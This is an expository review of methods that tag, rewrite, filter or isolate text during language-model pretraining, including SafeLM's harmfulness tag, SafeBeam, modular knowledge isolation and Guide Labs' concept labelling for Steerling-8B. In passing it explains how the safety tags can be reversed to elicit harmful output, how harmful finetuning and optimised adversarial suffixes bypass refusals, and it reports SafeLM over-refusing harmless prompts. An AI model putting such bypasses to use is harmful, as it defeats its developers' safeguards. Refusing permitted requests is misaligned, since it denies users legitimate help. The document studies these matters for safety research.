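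Adding a subject tag to the length tag raised the win rate to 24.7%, while 1.9% of the answers exceeded the limit, so the two tags worked together. Changing the quality tag from the lowest quarter to the highest had a more modest effect, raising the win rate against the model without tags from 48.2% to 56.5%. The scoring model that had graded the training data also judged that test. D'Souza and colleagues did not test tags that contradict the question.

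These tags were added too late to speed up pretraining, but one of them controlled length almost completely. Meta-tokens speed up pretraining but don't control anything. Faster learning and better steering are separate benefits, so a gain in test scores from a tag isn't evidence that a user can steer with it.

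## 2025 to 2026: tagging harmful text instead of removing it

Web text contains abuse, scams and instructions for hurting people, and most developers remove at least some of this material. *Beam Model Technical Report* (2026), for example, describes automated filters that removed "not safe for work" content and sensitive personal details from the pretraining data. Developers can also rewrite harmful text, tag it, or confine what the model learns from it to a separate set of weights.

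| Treatment | What the model trains on | What the finished model knows |
|---|---|---|
| Removing | The rest of the corpus | Only what it can infer from other text |
| Rewriting | A harmless version of the page | The facts, without the original wording |
| Tagging | The original page with a tag | Everything, linked to the tag |
| Isolating | The original page, which mainly changes one set of weights | Everything, until the developer deletes those weights |

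### Scoring and tagging harmful pages

*Safety Pretraining* (Maini, Goyal and colleagues, 2025) combined removal, rewriting and tagging in SafeLM, a model with 1.7 billion parameters. GPT-4o-mini scored a sample of web pages from 0 (safe) to 5 (very harmful), and the team trained a small classifier on 10,000 examples. They scored the pretraining data with both this classifier and a 7-billion-parameter language model, and kept the higher score.

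Taking the higher score misses fewer harmful pages but flags more harmless ones. In one odd mistake, Llama 3.1 8B, another model the team tried, gave a score of 4 to an article about a student's robotic sunglasses, citing self-harm and radiation. *Synthetic Persona Pretraining* later used a released version of the small classifier on a different corpus. Claude Opus 4.6 regraded a sample of pages with a score of 5 and agreed on only about 3% of them.

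The score determined how the team rewrote a page. Llama 3.1 8B turned pages with scores of 1 to 3 into lessons, podcasts and other educational formats. The caption of a postcard showing a lynching, for instance, became a conversation in which a parent explains the picture to a child. Pages with scores of 4 or 5 became dialogues in which an assistant refuses a harmful request and explains why. The team also used these dialogues to produce "moral education" articles that teach the same lessons.

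For tagging, the team kept the original harmful text and inserted a special token at random positions, about one for every 20 tokens. Safe text never contains this token. It differs from the Wikipedia address that lowered toxicity in MeCo, because it marks text to avoid and not a source to imitate. It also differs from the "bad" token of Korbak and colleagues, which always came before the sentence it described. Here the model learns to predict the tag from the text around it. Before any tag has appeared, an ideal predictor would give it roughly this probability:

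p(tag next | text so far) ≈ 0.05 × p(harmful | text so far)

The probability is therefore near 5% in clearly harmful text and near 0 in safe text, so a program can use it to measure how harmful a text is becoming.

### Writing away from the tag

SafeBeam, the program that Maini and colleagues built for this, is a version of beam search, which develops several candidate texts at once. It repeats four steps:

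1. It extends each candidate with several likely next tokens.
2. It runs the model on every extended text to get the probability that the tag comes next.
3. It discards the half of the extended texts with the highest tag probabilities.
4. From the remaining half, it keeps the texts that the model considers most likely.

The invented example below has a single candidate, "My neighbor is away, so I will", and SafeBeam keeps one extension.

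| Next word | Probability of the word | Probability that the tag follows | Outcome |
|---|---|---|---|
| rob | 0.40 | 0.0200 | Discarded |
| sneak | 0.30 | 0.0080 | Discarded |
| water | 0.20 | 0.0002 | Kept |
| feed | 0.10 | 0.0001 | Passes the filter but is less likely than "water" |

This implements part of Dearnaley's proposal to use the probability of a "deceit" tag as a warning. But SafeBeam only compares candidates with each other, so it keeps half of them even if all are harmful and discards half even if all are harmless. It also runs the model on every extension, which takes much more computing than ordinary sampling.

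### How much the tag adds

Maini and colleagues finetuned each model to hold conversations and refuse harmful requests. They then finetuned it again on GSM8K, a set of school mathematics problems, because even harmless finetuning can make a model refuse harmful requests less often. The table shows how often the models complied with harmful requests afterwards. From the third row on, each row adds one measure to those used in the row above.

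| Pretraining | Harmful requests that succeeded |
|---|---|
| Unfiltered text | 38.8% |
| Only pages with a score of 0 | 43.8% |
| Adding rewritten pages | 33.6% |
| Adding refusals | 25.1% |
| Adding moral education | 20.0% |
| Adding tags | About 8% |

Tagging more than halved the rate that the other measures had reached. SafeBeam probably accounts for much of this reduction, because *Beyond Safe Data* (Li, Tang and colleagues, 2026) reports that the tags are substantially less effective without it. When Maini and colleagues introduced the tag only during finetuning, the rate was about 30%, so seeing the tag throughout pretraining evidently helped.

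The other measures had little effect on general ability. The model trained with rewritten pages, refusals and moral education averaged 42.9% on nine standard tests, compared with 42.8% for the model trained on unfiltered text. The evidence on excessive refusals is mixed. Maini and colleagues found no increase in refusals on 300 harmless requests about sensitive topics. In *Synthetic Persona Pretraining*, however, SafeLM refused 33.2% of harmless prompts, about twice as many as that team's own models. When the team applied its own finetuning to SafeLM's base model, the resulting model refused only 17.3% of harmless prompts but complied with more harmful ones. Part of SafeLM's safety may therefore come from refusing too readily.

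### When to start

The SafeLM team applied these measures from the first step of pretraining. Sam, Goyal and colleagues (2026) tested later starts in *When Should We Introduce Safety Interventions During Pretraining?* They trained 1.7-billion-parameter models on 600 billion tokens, beginning with only safe text and adding the rewritten pages, refusals and tagged text after 0%, 20% or 60% of the tokens, or never (100%). The table shows which starting point made the model safest.

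| Test | Ordinary sampling | SafeBeam |
|---|---|---|
| Base model | 20% or 60% | 0% |
| After finetuning for conversation | 20% or 60% | 0% |
| After further finetuning on GSM8K | About 20% | 0% |
| Prompts with an optimised adversarial ending | No clear difference | 20% or 60% |

In the last test, a program searched for a string of tokens that would make the model comply when added to a harmful request.

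SafeBeam may benefit from an early start because it depends on an accurate tag probability, and starting early gives the model more training in predicting the tag. Probes support this explanation. A linear classifier could separate safe from harmful text most easily in the activations of models trained with tags from the start. But on the adversarial endings, SafeBeam worked better with a later start.

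Sam and colleagues suggest that, for ordinary sampling, a model should learn basic language and facts before it learns about safety. The experiment cannot establish this, because a model that starts learning about safety later also sees fewer rewritten pages and refusals. But the amount of this text does not fully explain the results, since the models that saw the most were not always the safest. On general tests, the model that started earliest had the highest average, 37.2%, compared with 35.6% for the model that started at 60%.

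### Removing knowledge or isolating it

Some filters target dangerous knowledge, such as how to make a biological weapon, rather than offensive or harmful text in general. *Deep Ignorance* (2025) tested this kind of filtering on a 6.9-billion-parameter model. *Shaping capabilities with token-level data filtering* (Rathi and Radford, 2026) reports that this model was ten times as resistant to adversarial finetuning as the best safeguards added after pretraining.

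Rathi and Radford filtered individual tokens because an otherwise harmless page can contain a few dangerous sentences. Their largest model had 1.8 billion parameters, too few for dangerous abilities to show up clearly in tests, so the researchers removed medical knowledge as a stand-in. They used a classifier to mark medical tokens, then tested two ways of filtering them. In one, the tokens stayed in the input, but the model was not trained to predict them. In the other, a placeholder replaced them.

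The largest model trained with placeholders predicted medical text only as well as an unfiltered model trained with less than 1/7,000 of the compute. Removing whole documents was equivalent to cutting compute by a factor of only about 30. Filtered models scored around chance on two medical exams but lost no noticeable ability in other subjects, including biology.

Filtering harmful text out of the training data withholds the knowledge from every user, including a biosecurity lab that needs it. Training a separate model for each group of users would be expensive. *Modular Pretraining Enables Access Control* (Roland, Cubuktepe et al., 2026) presents an alternative, developed with the AI company Anthropic. The method adds a small module of extra neurons to every layer for each sensitive subject. When the model trains on text labeled as virology, it uses both the general weights and the virology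 module, but the text mainly changes the module. The developer can later delete the module for most users and keep it for the lab.

The label therefore decides which weights learn from the text, and is neither an input nor a target for the model. Roland and colleagues tested this on a model with 800 million parameters, using 16 billion tokens of general text and about 40 million tokens from each of four fields: virology, cybersecurity, nuclear physics and specialist code. Deleting a module removed the knowledge almost as well as filtering the data, and the knowledge stayed hard to recover when the team finetuned the model on the sensitive material. With a method that erases knowledge after pretraining, the same finetuning returned the model nearly to the level of one trained on all the data.

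The results were similar for models from 50 million to 5 billion parameters. When only half of the data was labelled, modules isolated the knowledge better than filtering did, because filtering treats every unlabelled page as safe. Roland and colleagues let all modules learn from unlabelled pages, and the relevant module learned the most. Anthropic has not used the method in its production models, and the team has not yet worked out how to finetune a modular model to follow instructions.

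### Whether a model needs to read harmful text

One argument for tagging is that a model has to train on harmful text to recognise it. Maini and colleagues found that harmful requests succeeded more often when the model had trained only on pages with a score of 0. This filter also removed mildly sensitive pages, so the loss of ordinary text about difficult subjects may have contributed to the result. Prabhumoye and colleagues had found that offensive-language detection got worse after they deleted toxic documents. In tests by Sam and colleagues, the base model trained only on safe text was the least safe under ordinary sampling, but its training data also lacked the rewritten pages and refusals.

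*Synthetic Persona Pretraining* tested inserting moral comments into pretraining documents. In one version, the harmful documents were in the model's context, but it learned to predict only the comments. This model followed the intended values barely better than one trained without comments, so learning to predict the harmful text seems to have helped.

Other results favour filtering. Korbak and colleagues found that it was among the most effective methods against hostile prompts. Rathi and Radford found that models trained without medical tokens learned to refuse medical questions better than unfiltered models did. The two sets of results may be compatible, because recognising a subject is easier than recognising harm. A model can identify a medical question from the word "dosage", but it needs some exposure to insults to distinguish them from jokes.

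Removing harmful pages may also leave enough information for a model to work out harmful answers. Li and colleagues tested this in an artificial world of drugs and their effects. They treated "drug B causes heart failure" as a harmless warning, but considered it harmful to answer a request for a drug that causes heart failure. They finetuned every model to refuse such requests, then finetuned it again on harmless data:

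| Pretraining | Harmful requests that succeeded | Accuracy on safe questions |
|---|---|---|
| Harmful answers removed | 43.2% | Not stated |
| Harmful answers rewritten | 62.0% | Not stated |
| All mentions of dangerous effects removed | Close to 0% | 53.9% |
| Harmful answers removed, safety labels added | 2.2% | 75.0% |

The model could evidently reverse the warnings. Removing the warnings as well prevented this, but the model also lost much of its useful knowledge. The models were small, with 135 million parameters, and the world was simple, so the percentages are weak evidence about real medical advice. But they show that a model can still be able to give harmful answers after every harmful answer is deleted from its training data.

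### Whether the tag keeps harmful text separate

Tagging is also supposed to keep harmful text out of the model's ordinary output. SafeLM's random tag positions make this difficult. With a 5% chance of a tag at each position, about 36% of harmful passages would have no tag in their first 20 tokens (0.95²⁰ = 0.36). The model therefore learns to start harmful passages without a tag, and it can do so during ordinary sampling. Li and colleagues raise the related problem that a tag can appear before the harmful words it is supposed to mark.

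Their own method labels every chunk, including the safe ones. They split each document into chunks of up to 100 words, and a small classifier judges whether each is safe. The label comes after the chunk and names the type of harm, if any. An unsafe label is followed by the end-of-document token, so a model that labels its own text unsafe should then stop. This lets the model monitor itself with ordinary sampling, but as with other tags placed after the text, users can't set the label in advance.

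The team trained a 1.7-billion-parameter model this way on 100 billion tokens, then finetuned it on conversations with the same labels. It detected 91.2% of unsafe responses, compared with 80.4% for a model that saw the labels only during finetuning. A slightly smaller share of the responses it flagged were unsafe, 94.9% compared with 97.8% for the other model.

### Finetuning and access to the weights

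SafeLM's tags still worked after finetuning on school mathematics, but they offered little protection against finetuning meant to cause harm. After Li and colleagues finetuned SafeLM on harmful requests and answers, more than 75% of new harmful requests succeeded. With SafeBeam, somewhat more than 60% still did.

Their own model's rate under the same attack was much lower, at 7%. But that test assumed that the developer controls both the finetuning and how people use the model. The developer mixed a few original safety examples into the attacker's data and started every reply with the token that opens a safety label. Without these two measures, the rate rose to 79.5%, and even harmless finetuning raised it from 0% to 20.75%.

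*Synthetic Persona Pretraining* found the same weakness with harmless data. After finetuning on 60,000 chemistry examples, direct harmful requests succeeded 20% to 60% of the time, depending on the model, up from about 2%. Early training on moral comments gave no clear protection. Adding 3,000 of the earlier safety examples brought the rate back to about 2% for every model, but someone who wants harmful answers would leave those examples out.

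The main objection to tagging, which Dearnaley's readers raised, is that harmful knowledge remains in the model and a tag can elicit it. Anyone with SafeLM's weights could put the harmfulness tag in a prompt, or reverse SafeBeam so that it keeps the candidates with the highest tag probabilities.

Someone who recovers a model's ability to write insults gains little that they could not find online, so a tag that helps the model recognise abuse may be worth the risk. But for knowledge that could help someone build a weapon, the current evidence favors filtering the data or deleting a module before release. Neither makes relearning impossible, but both resisted hostile finetuning much better than tags did.

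### A token for a well-behaved character

A token can also mark the behavior a developer wants. Li and colleagues cite work by Tice and colleagues, who substantially reduced misaligned actions by adding text about well-behaved AI systems to the training data. Tice's team did not expect to recommend removing discussions of AI misbehavior, because a model trained without them might reason poorly about the risks of AI. They were interested in using a special token instead. In theory, the model could train on everything people write about AI, while the token stood for a separate character without the bad associations.

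In the team's first trial, a new token served as the name of a character who was always portrayed positively. The token appeared only in stories, and only in a late phase of pretraining. Telling the model that it was this character made its choices somewhat better aligned, but synthetic documents about good AI behavior worked better. The team suspects that the long stories contained too few direct descriptions of how the character should behave.

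*Synthetic Persona Pretraining* then took a more direct approach, adding short first-person comments to about 10% of the pretraining documents. A language model wrote the comments, judging each text by a written set of values. Half of the annotated text was harmful and half harmless. A special token came before each comment, and the same token later marked the assistant's turn in conversations. The loss excluded this token, so the model being trained learned what to write after it but not when to produce it.

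The team trained 3-billion-parameter models on 500 billion tokens. In unfamiliar moral dilemmas, the model that saw comments from the start chose the risky option 18 percentage points less often than a model trained without comments. Adding the comments only at the end of pretraining brought no such improvement. But late comments worked at least as well as early ones in helping the model resist prompts designed to get around refusals.

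Using the token in finetuning instead of an ordinary assistant label had only a small effect. The improvement in the dilemmas required finetuning answers that matched the comments' style and values. When the team finetuned models with the token and then replaced it with the plain word "assistant" in tests, the models' refusals broke down but their values barely changed. The values had evidently generalized beyond the token, while the refusals still depended on the exact format of the conversation.

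## December 2025: labelling a 1.5-trillion-token corpus chunk by chunk

A harmfulness tag covers only one property of a text. To let users set the topic, purpose and tone of each passage, a developer needs many labels for every chunk, far more than people could write by hand. *Atlas* (Monson, Azim and Adebayo, 2025) describes how the company Guide Labs automated the labelling of a 1.5-trillion-token corpus, using about 33,000 concepts such as "Planetary moons" and "Interpersonal disputes". Guide Labs wanted the labels to train Steerling-8B, a language model with internal concepts that people can inspect and adjust. Its technical report on the model, *Scaling Inherently Interpretable Language Models* (2026), gives more detail on the labels and their quality.

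First, a large language model writes free-form tags for a sample of the text. Clustering then turns the tags into a fixed list of concepts, and a small model assigns those concepts to the whole corpus.

### Cutting documents into chunks

The sample contained 6.6 million documents, spread evenly over web pages, academic writing, mathematics, code and question-and-answer text. A program split each document into sentences and joined consecutive sentences into chunks of up to 150 tokens for general text and 256 for mathematics and code, where a single idea often takes more space. For example, if four sentences of general text had 40, 55, 30 and 70 tokens, the first three would form a chunk of 125 tokens and the fourth would start the next one. A sentence above the limit became its own chunk, but the program dropped any sentence over 50,000 tokens. This produced 44 million chunks, or between six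 and seven per document on average.

Monson and colleagues labelled chunks because language models often label whole documents badly. A long document covers several unrelated subjects, and the model tends to summarise it in a few broad terms. Guide Labs gives the example of a web page about Pokémon, which the program split into these two chunks:

| Content of the chunk | Main topic | Purpose | Tone |
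|---|---|---|---|
| How a game calculates the odds of finding a rare "shiny" Pokémon | gaming, mechanics, video games, Pokémon, shiny mechanics | informational guide, explanatory, how-to | neutral, informative, technical |
| A fishing trip in an episode of the television series | fiction, media franchise, anime, Pokémon, adventure | narrative, storytelling, character development | casual, descriptive, lighthearted |

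A label for the whole page would probably be "Pokémon", which fits both chunks but does not distinguish them.

Monson and colleagues' cutting rule counts tokens and keeps sentences whole, but it ignores paragraph breaks and changes of subject. It therefore doesn't ensure that each chunk is a complete unit of meaning, although they write that it does. The rule also seems to work poorly on code. Chunks of code in Steerling's pretraining data average 288 tokens (91.4 billion tokens in 317 million chunks), which is above the limit of 256. Code has few sentence endings, so the chunking program may often have found nowhere to cut, although the average and the limit could also be based on different tokenizers.

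### A form with fields

Mistral Small 3.1, a language model with 24 billion parameters, wrote the tags by filling in a form for each chunk. The fields depend on the kind of text:

| Kind of text | Fields |
|---|---|
| Web pages and general text | Main topic, purpose, tone, minor topics |
| Mathematics | Area, purpose, method, structure (such as a lemma or worked example), minor topics |
| Code | Main topic, style, type of document, purpose, minor topics |
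| Scientific writing | Main topic, purpose, method, minor topics |

Within a field, the tags run from broad to narrow. Monson and colleagues illustrate this with a short passage about a Mesopotamian myth in which Enkimdu, a farmer, and the god Dumuzi compete for the goddess Inanna:

| Field | Broad tag | Narrow tag |
|---|---|---|
| Main topic | mythology | mesopotamian-mythology |
| Purpose | educational-information | mythological-summary |
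| Minor topic | character-relationships | character-conflicts |

Separate fields get the model to record details it might otherwise leave out. If it had to give only a topic, it could write "mythology" and omit that the passage summarises a myth instead of telling it as a story. Users need that distinction to steer the style. Each chunk received 10 to 15 tags on average.

The team chose Mistral for its reliability. Phi models got stuck repeating text, and Qwen 2.5 7B had good reading comprehension but often filled in the wrong number of fields. With 44 million chunks, formatting errors in 1% of the answers would have made 440,000 of them unusable.

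### From 14 million tags to 33,000 concepts

The result was nearly 500 million tags, of which 14 million were different. Most of these appeared fewer than five times, too rarely for a model to learn what they mean. Many were also near-synonyms, such as "icy satellites" and "frozen planet". Guide Labs reduced them to a usable list in six steps:

1. **Cleaning.** A program removes differences in hyphens, slashes and spacing, so that "astronomical-objects" and "astronomical objects" become one tag.
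2. **Embedding.** A small language model turns each tag into a vector of 768 numbers. Tags with similar meanings get similar vectors.
3. **Clustering.** An algorithm called k-means sorts the vectors into 80,000 groups.
4. **Filtering.** Mistral rates how well the tags in each group belong together, and the team removes the groups with low ratings.
5. **Naming.** Mistral reads 50 to 100 tags from each remaining group and writes a name of up to six words and a one-sentence description.
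6. **Merging.** A program finds groups with very similar names and descriptions, and Mistral writes a new name for each merged group.

K-means starts with 80,000 points, the centres of the groups. It assigns every tag to the nearest centre, moves each centre to the average of its tags and repeats, which reduces this sum:

Σ ‖vector of the tag − centre of its group‖²

The user has to choose the number of groups. Too few groups put unrelated tags together, and too many split one idea across several groups. Monson and colleagues tried nine values between 100 and 100,000. Standard measures of cluster quality did not show which was best, so the team relied on Mistral's ratings, which stopped improving at 60,000 to 80,000 groups.

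For the filter, Mistral rated three samples of tags from each group on a scale from 1 to 10. A group passed if the tags closest to its centre scored at least 9, a random sample at least 8 and the tags at its edge at least 7. One failed group shown in the technical report contains "karrablast", "karol", "kadare" and "kalendar", which share little except their first letters. The filter removed 17,443 groups and left 62,557. The first round of merging reduced the groups to about 39,000, and further rounds with a lower similarity threshold left just over 33,000.

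A chunk does not keep its original tags. It gets the concepts that the tags ended up in, which can change the meaning. These are the concepts for the passage about Inanna:

| Tag | Concept |
|---|---|
| mythology | Mythological narratives |
| mesopotamian-mythology | Ancient Mesopotamian studies |
| god-relationships | Divine being classifications |
| goddess-suitors | Divine Feminine Figures |
| character-conflicts | Interpersonal disputes |

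The passage is about a courtship, and "Goddess-suitors" referred to the two rivals. The new concept omits the courtship and covers the attributes of goddesses. A user who sets "Divine being classifications" to get a story about relationships between gods might get a catalogue of gods instead.

Before building the list, Monson and colleagues considered taking concepts from a sparse autoencoder, a network that rewrites a model's internal activations as a few active features. They rejected this because people cannot always interpret such features. Castillo and colleagues later did take their concepts from a sparse autoencoder.

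The finished list covers some subjects in far more detail than others. Science accounts for 38% of the concepts, and mathematical analysis, geometry and algebra alone have more than 3,700. Guide Labs attributes this to the composition of the pretraining data, but the balanced sample probably explains much of the emphasis on science. The sample gave mathematics, code and academic writing as much weight as web pages, although about 84% of the pretraining data is web text. Everyday subjects may therefore have coarser concepts than their share of the corpus would justify.

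### Labelling the other chunks

The full corpus has about 11 billion chunks, 250 times as many as the sample. Gao and colleagues had already found it expensive to generate one short topic per document with an 8-billion-parameter model. Guide Labs therefore trained a much smaller model, the annotator, to assign the concepts. It is based on Qwen3-Embedding-0.6B, which has about 600 million parameters and turns a chunk into a vector of 1,024 numbers. Each concept also has a vector, and the annotator compares the two by multiplying them number by number and adding up the results:

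score = text vector · concept vector

Each chunk gets the concepts whose scores pass a threshold, up to a maximum number. Three shorter lists have their own classifiers: about 80 tones, 38 references to demographic groups and 8 labels relevant to AI alignment. Guide Labs wrote these lists in advance instead of deriving them from clusters. With the roughly 33,606 content concepts, there are 33,732 labels in total.

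The annotator was trained on 2.3 million chunks of the sample, selected so that rare concepts had enough examples. Mistral had labelled the concepts present in each chunk but not those absent from it. If Mistral omitted "Planetary moons" for a text about Jupiter's moon Io, treating the gap as a "no" would train the annotator to make the same omission. The training method therefore treats a missing label as unknown and only discourages overconfident predictions about it.

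About 40% of the tokens in Steerling's pretraining data come from synthetic questions and answers based on web pages. The annotator had to label this text too, but the sample apparently included none of it, since Guide Labs does not list it among the sample's sources. The quality tests used only chunks from the sample, so they do not show how well the annotator handles the synthetic text.

### What a 97% success rate permits

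Monson and colleagues report a success rate of about 97%, both for the concepts derived from Mistral's tags and for those predicted by the annotator. A label counts as a success if it scores at least 2 on a scale from 1 to 5, where 1 means that the concept is absent from the text, 2 that it is "weakly present/tangentially related", 3 that it is moderately present, and 5 that it is central. The label "Agriculture" might get a 2 for the passage about Inanna, because one of her suitors is a farmer. About 3% of the labels therefore had nothing to do with their chunks, but the success rate does not measure how many of the others would be useful for steering.

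The annotator's 97% also comes from the chunks that it had trained on. Guide Labs later tested it on 597,000 chunks that it had not seen:

| Labels | Average score | Labels scoring at least 2 | Chunks averaging at least 2 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mistral's free-form tags | 3.62 | 97.5% | 99.9% |
| Concepts derived from those tags | 3.50 | 98.0% | 99.7% |
| Concepts predicted by the annotator, new chunks | 2.94 | Not stated | 95.5% |

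The bottom row matters most because the annotator labelled the full corpus. Its 95.5% is the share of chunks whose average score passes, not the share of labels that are correct. A chunk with scores of 5, 1, 1 and 1 averages 2 and passes, although three of its four labels are wrong. The annotator's lower average may partly reflect its larger number of labels, about eight rated concepts per chunk compared with about four for the concepts derived from tags.

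Mistral Small 3.1 produced nearly all the scores, and it had also written the tags, rated the groups and named the concepts. If it gets a subject wrong, it may rate its own mistakes as correct. Monson and colleagues describe the annotator's score as a comparison with human ratings, but people cannot have rated 2.3 million chunks. Human annotators did check the free-form tags and the concepts derived from them, using 50 chunks at each stage. Their scores were about 0.4 points higher than Mistral's, which is reassuring, but the sample is very small. Guide Labs reports no human check of the annotator's predictions.

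Another study tested whether the names of the concepts make sense to people. Nine annotators shared 100 concepts between them, with a median of three people per concept. For each concept, they saw only the words that are unusually common in its chunks, ranked by this ratio:

lift = p(word | concept) / p(word)

The annotators judged the words to form a recognizable concept in 55% of their responses, and incoherent or noisy in 17%. Eight annotators then rated possible names for 34 of the concepts from 1 to 5, without knowing where each name came from. Mistral's names averaged 3.98, names written by people 3.50, and names of similar but different concepts 2.72 or less. A user who searches the list for something to steer can therefore usually trust the names. The study did not test whether the concepts are attached to the right chunks.

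### A public version with ten billion tokens

In March 2026, Guide Labs released labels for part of FineWeb-Edu, the collection of educational web pages that Fan and colleagues had used. Monson (2026), in *The FineWeb Concept Atlas*, gives its size as 14,868,862 documents, 95,486,049 chunks and 10.18 billion tokens, or about 107 tokens per chunk. The release has its own list of 16,790 concepts, which Guide Labs divides into four types:

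| Type | Examples | Number of concepts | Average labels per chunk |
|---|---|---|---|
| Content | Orbital mechanics, interior design | 12,786 | 5.68 |
| Entity | Zambia, the Bible | 3,386 | 0.63 |
| Tone | Persuasive, conversational | 587 | 6.90 |
| Document | News report, tutorial | 31 | 1.52 |

Anyone can download each chunk's text and labels, the concept descriptions, an index of chunks by concept, and a table of how often any two concepts occur together. In the dataset description, *FineWeb Atlas (v0)* (2026), Monson warns that the labels contain errors, especially for rarer concepts, and that some source text is garbled. Monson also acknowledges having no robust measure of how much the final clean-up improved the labels.

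Outsiders can use the release to check the method, but not the labels that Steerling trained on. Those labels cover a different corpus and use a different list, with no entities and far fewer tones. The released files also leave out Mistral's original tags, the quality scores and the annotator, so someone who finds a wrong label cannot tell whether Mistral, the clustering or the annotator caused it.

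### Errors that weaken steering

Wrong labels and missing labels do different damage. Suppose that 100 out of 1,000 chunks are funny, that the errors are random, and that a model learns the resulting statistics perfectly:

| Labels | Chance of humor with the tag | Chance of humor without the tag |
|---|---|---|
| All correct | 100% | 0% |
| Half of the funny chunks have no tag | 100% | 50/950 = 5.3% |
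| All funny chunks and 100 others have the tag | 100/200 = 50% | 0% |

Wrong humor labels make setting the tag less effective at producing humor. When labels are missing, the model sees many untagged jokes in training, so leaving the tag out is a less reliable way to avoid humor. Real omissions also follow patterns. If Mistral labels puns but misses irony, the model will learn to associate the tag with puns rather than with humor in general.

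The quality scores cover only the labels a chunk has, so they cannot detect missing ones. A labeller that gave every chunk only one safe tag could score close to 100%. Atlas can lose a label when Mistral overlooks a concept, the filter removes a tag's group, or the annotator reaches its maximum number of labels. Readers could estimate the losses in the FineWeb release by labelling a few hundred chunks themselves before looking at the published labels.

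Vague tags can be correct and still give a user almost no control. In the FineWeb release, "matter-of-fact" applies to 83.58% of the chunks and "Informational" to 79.82%, and three quarters of the chunks have both. The frequency of a tag limits how much it can change the output of an ideal model:

p(text | tag) = p(text and tag) / p(tag) ≤ p(text) / p(tag)

Setting "matter-of-fact" can therefore make a text at most 1/0.8358, or about 1.2, times as likely as in the corpus overall. A tag that applies to one chunk in a thousand could make a text up to 1,000 times as likely. The absence of a very common tag is more informative than its presence, since only about a sixth of the chunks lack "matter-of-fact".

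Some tags may describe the whole document when they should describe the chunk. Ficler and Goldberg had this problem when every sentence in a film review received the score of the whole review. Atlas reduces it by labelling each chunk separately, but a format such as "tutorial" can still apply to every chunk. Earlier chunks then reveal the format, so learning the tag does little to improve the model's predictions. The FineWeb release would allow a simple test, in which a judge scores each chunk against its own labels and against those of another chunk from the same document. If the two scores were nearly the same, the labels would mostly describe the document. Guide Labs reports no such test.

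Labelling chunks separately also has a drawback, because the annotator cannot see the surrounding text. A chunk that begins "He rejected the offer" could come from a myth, a company takeover or a football transfer. The problem is worst where a boundary splits an idea. An article might report a rumor at the end of one chunk and refute it at the start of the next, so the annotator would label the rumor without seeing the correction. If a joke has its setup in one chunk and its punch line in another, the annotator may label only the punch line as humor. Setting the humor tag at the start of a text would then request a punch line without a setup.

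The FineWeb release has flags for overlong chunks and segmentation errors, but a boundary between two complete sentences can split an idea without triggering either flag. Monson and colleagues call chunks of this size essential, but they do not compare them with longer chunks or with cuts at paragraph breaks.

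## 2026: tags used to train a model's internal concepts

Guide Labs made these labels for Steerling-8B, a model with 8.4 billion parameters. It used them to train a layer near the end of the network to recognize which concepts a passage contains, and the model's predictions pass through that layer. Unlike a model trained with control tokens, Steerling-8B never receives the labels as text. *Graphical Design of Interpretable Architectures* (2026) describes it as the largest publicly available language model that is interpretable by design.

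The concepts this model predicts help produce the next words, so a user can change the text by changing the concepts, whereas users normally can't set a label that a model only learns to predict. Another option is to feed labels in through a separate input channel, as a different team did in November 2026.

### From chunk labels to a concept layer

In the training text, an end-of-chunk token follows every chunk and marks where the chunk's labels stop applying. In Guide Labs' example, the chunk "Alice likes ice cream" has the labels "Female" and "Dessert". The labels mean that both concepts occur somewhere in the chunk, but they don't identify which words express them.

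Steerling-8B is a diffusion language model, trained to predict hidden tokens in a text from the visible ones. To generate text, it starts with a block of 64 hidden tokens after the prompt and fills them in over several steps. The concept layer does not depend on this design, and Guide Labs has also used it in smaller models that generate text from left to right.

Each prediction takes five steps:

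1. The main network of 32 layers produces a hidden state, a list of 4,096 numbers that summarises a position and its context.
2. A classifier gives each of the 33,732 labelled concepts an activation between 0 (absent) and 1 (present). These are the known concepts.
3. A second classifier does the same for 101,196 unknown concepts. They have no labels, and training determines what they represent.
4. Every concept has its own vector of 4,096 numbers. The model multiplies each vector by its activation, adds up the results, and adds a correction for whatever is still missing from the hidden state.
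5. The output layer turns this rebuilt state into a score for every token in the vocabulary.

The fourth step can be written as:

rebuilt state = known part + unknown part + correction

In the finished model, only the 32 strongest known concepts and the 128 strongest unknown ones contribute at each position.

### What the losses reward

Ismail, Nguyen and Adebayo (2025), in *Scaling Interpretable Language Models to 8 Billion Parameters*, introduced four losses for this design. Pretraining minimises their sum, with equal weights:

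| Loss | Formula | Purpose |
|---|---|---|
| Token | −log p(hidden token given visible tokens), averaged over the hidden tokens | Predict the text from the rebuilt state |
| Concept | −Σ [y log P + (1 − y) log(1 − P)] | Detect the labelled concepts |
| Reconstruction | ‖unknown part − (hidden state − true known part)‖² | Make the unknown concepts supply what the labels leave out |
| Independence | Squared covariances between the known and unknown parts, added up and scaled | Keep the unknown concepts from repeating the known ones |

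In the concept loss, y is 1 if the chunk has the label and 0 if it does not. P is the model's estimate that the concept occurs at least once in the chunk:

P = 1 − Π(1 − activation at each token)

If "Dessert" has activations of 0.1, 0.7 and 0.2 at three tokens, P is 1 − 0.9 × 0.3 × 0.8 = 0.784. If the label is present, the loss is −log 0.784 = 0.24. One high activation is enough to make the loss small, so the model can learn for itself which word expresses the concept.

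Ismail and colleagues describe a missing label as "unknown", but the formula sets y = 0 for it, which lowers the activation just as if the concept were really absent.

During pretraining, Guide Labs also replaced the predicted activations of known concepts with the true labels, always at first and half of the time in the second half of the run. This prevents the model from using a concept's activation to carry unrelated information. By the end of training, the model used only its own predictions, as it must when a prompt has no labels.

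### How raising a concept changes a word's score

The output layer has a vector for every word. A concept's contribution to a word's score is its activation multiplied by the match between the two vectors:

contribution = activation × (concept vector · word vector)

Take an invented example in which the model is completing "Before you move in, look at the" and can choose only "lease" or "garden". Three concepts are active:

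| Concept | Activation | Match with "lease" | Match with "garden" | Added to "lease" | Added to "garden" |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Tenancy law | 0.1 | 5.0 | −1.0 | 0.5 | −0.1 |
| Gardening | 0.6 | −0.5 | 4.0 | −0.3 | 2.4 |
| Home buying | 0.5 | 2.0 | 1.0 | 1.0 | 0.5 |
| Total | | | | 1.2 | 2.8 |

The difference of 1.6 gives "lease" a probability of 1/(1 + e^1.6), or 17%. Suppose a user raises tenancy law from 0.1 to 0.9. It then contributes 4.5 to "lease" and −0.9 to "garden", which brings their totals to 5.2 and 2.0. The probability of "lease" rises to 96%.

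The unknown concepts and the correction also add to each score, and the calculation assumes they stay the same. If the program recalculated the correction after the edit, the new correction would cancel the edit exactly, because the correction is defined as the difference between the concepts and the original hidden state.

### Training size and benchmark cost

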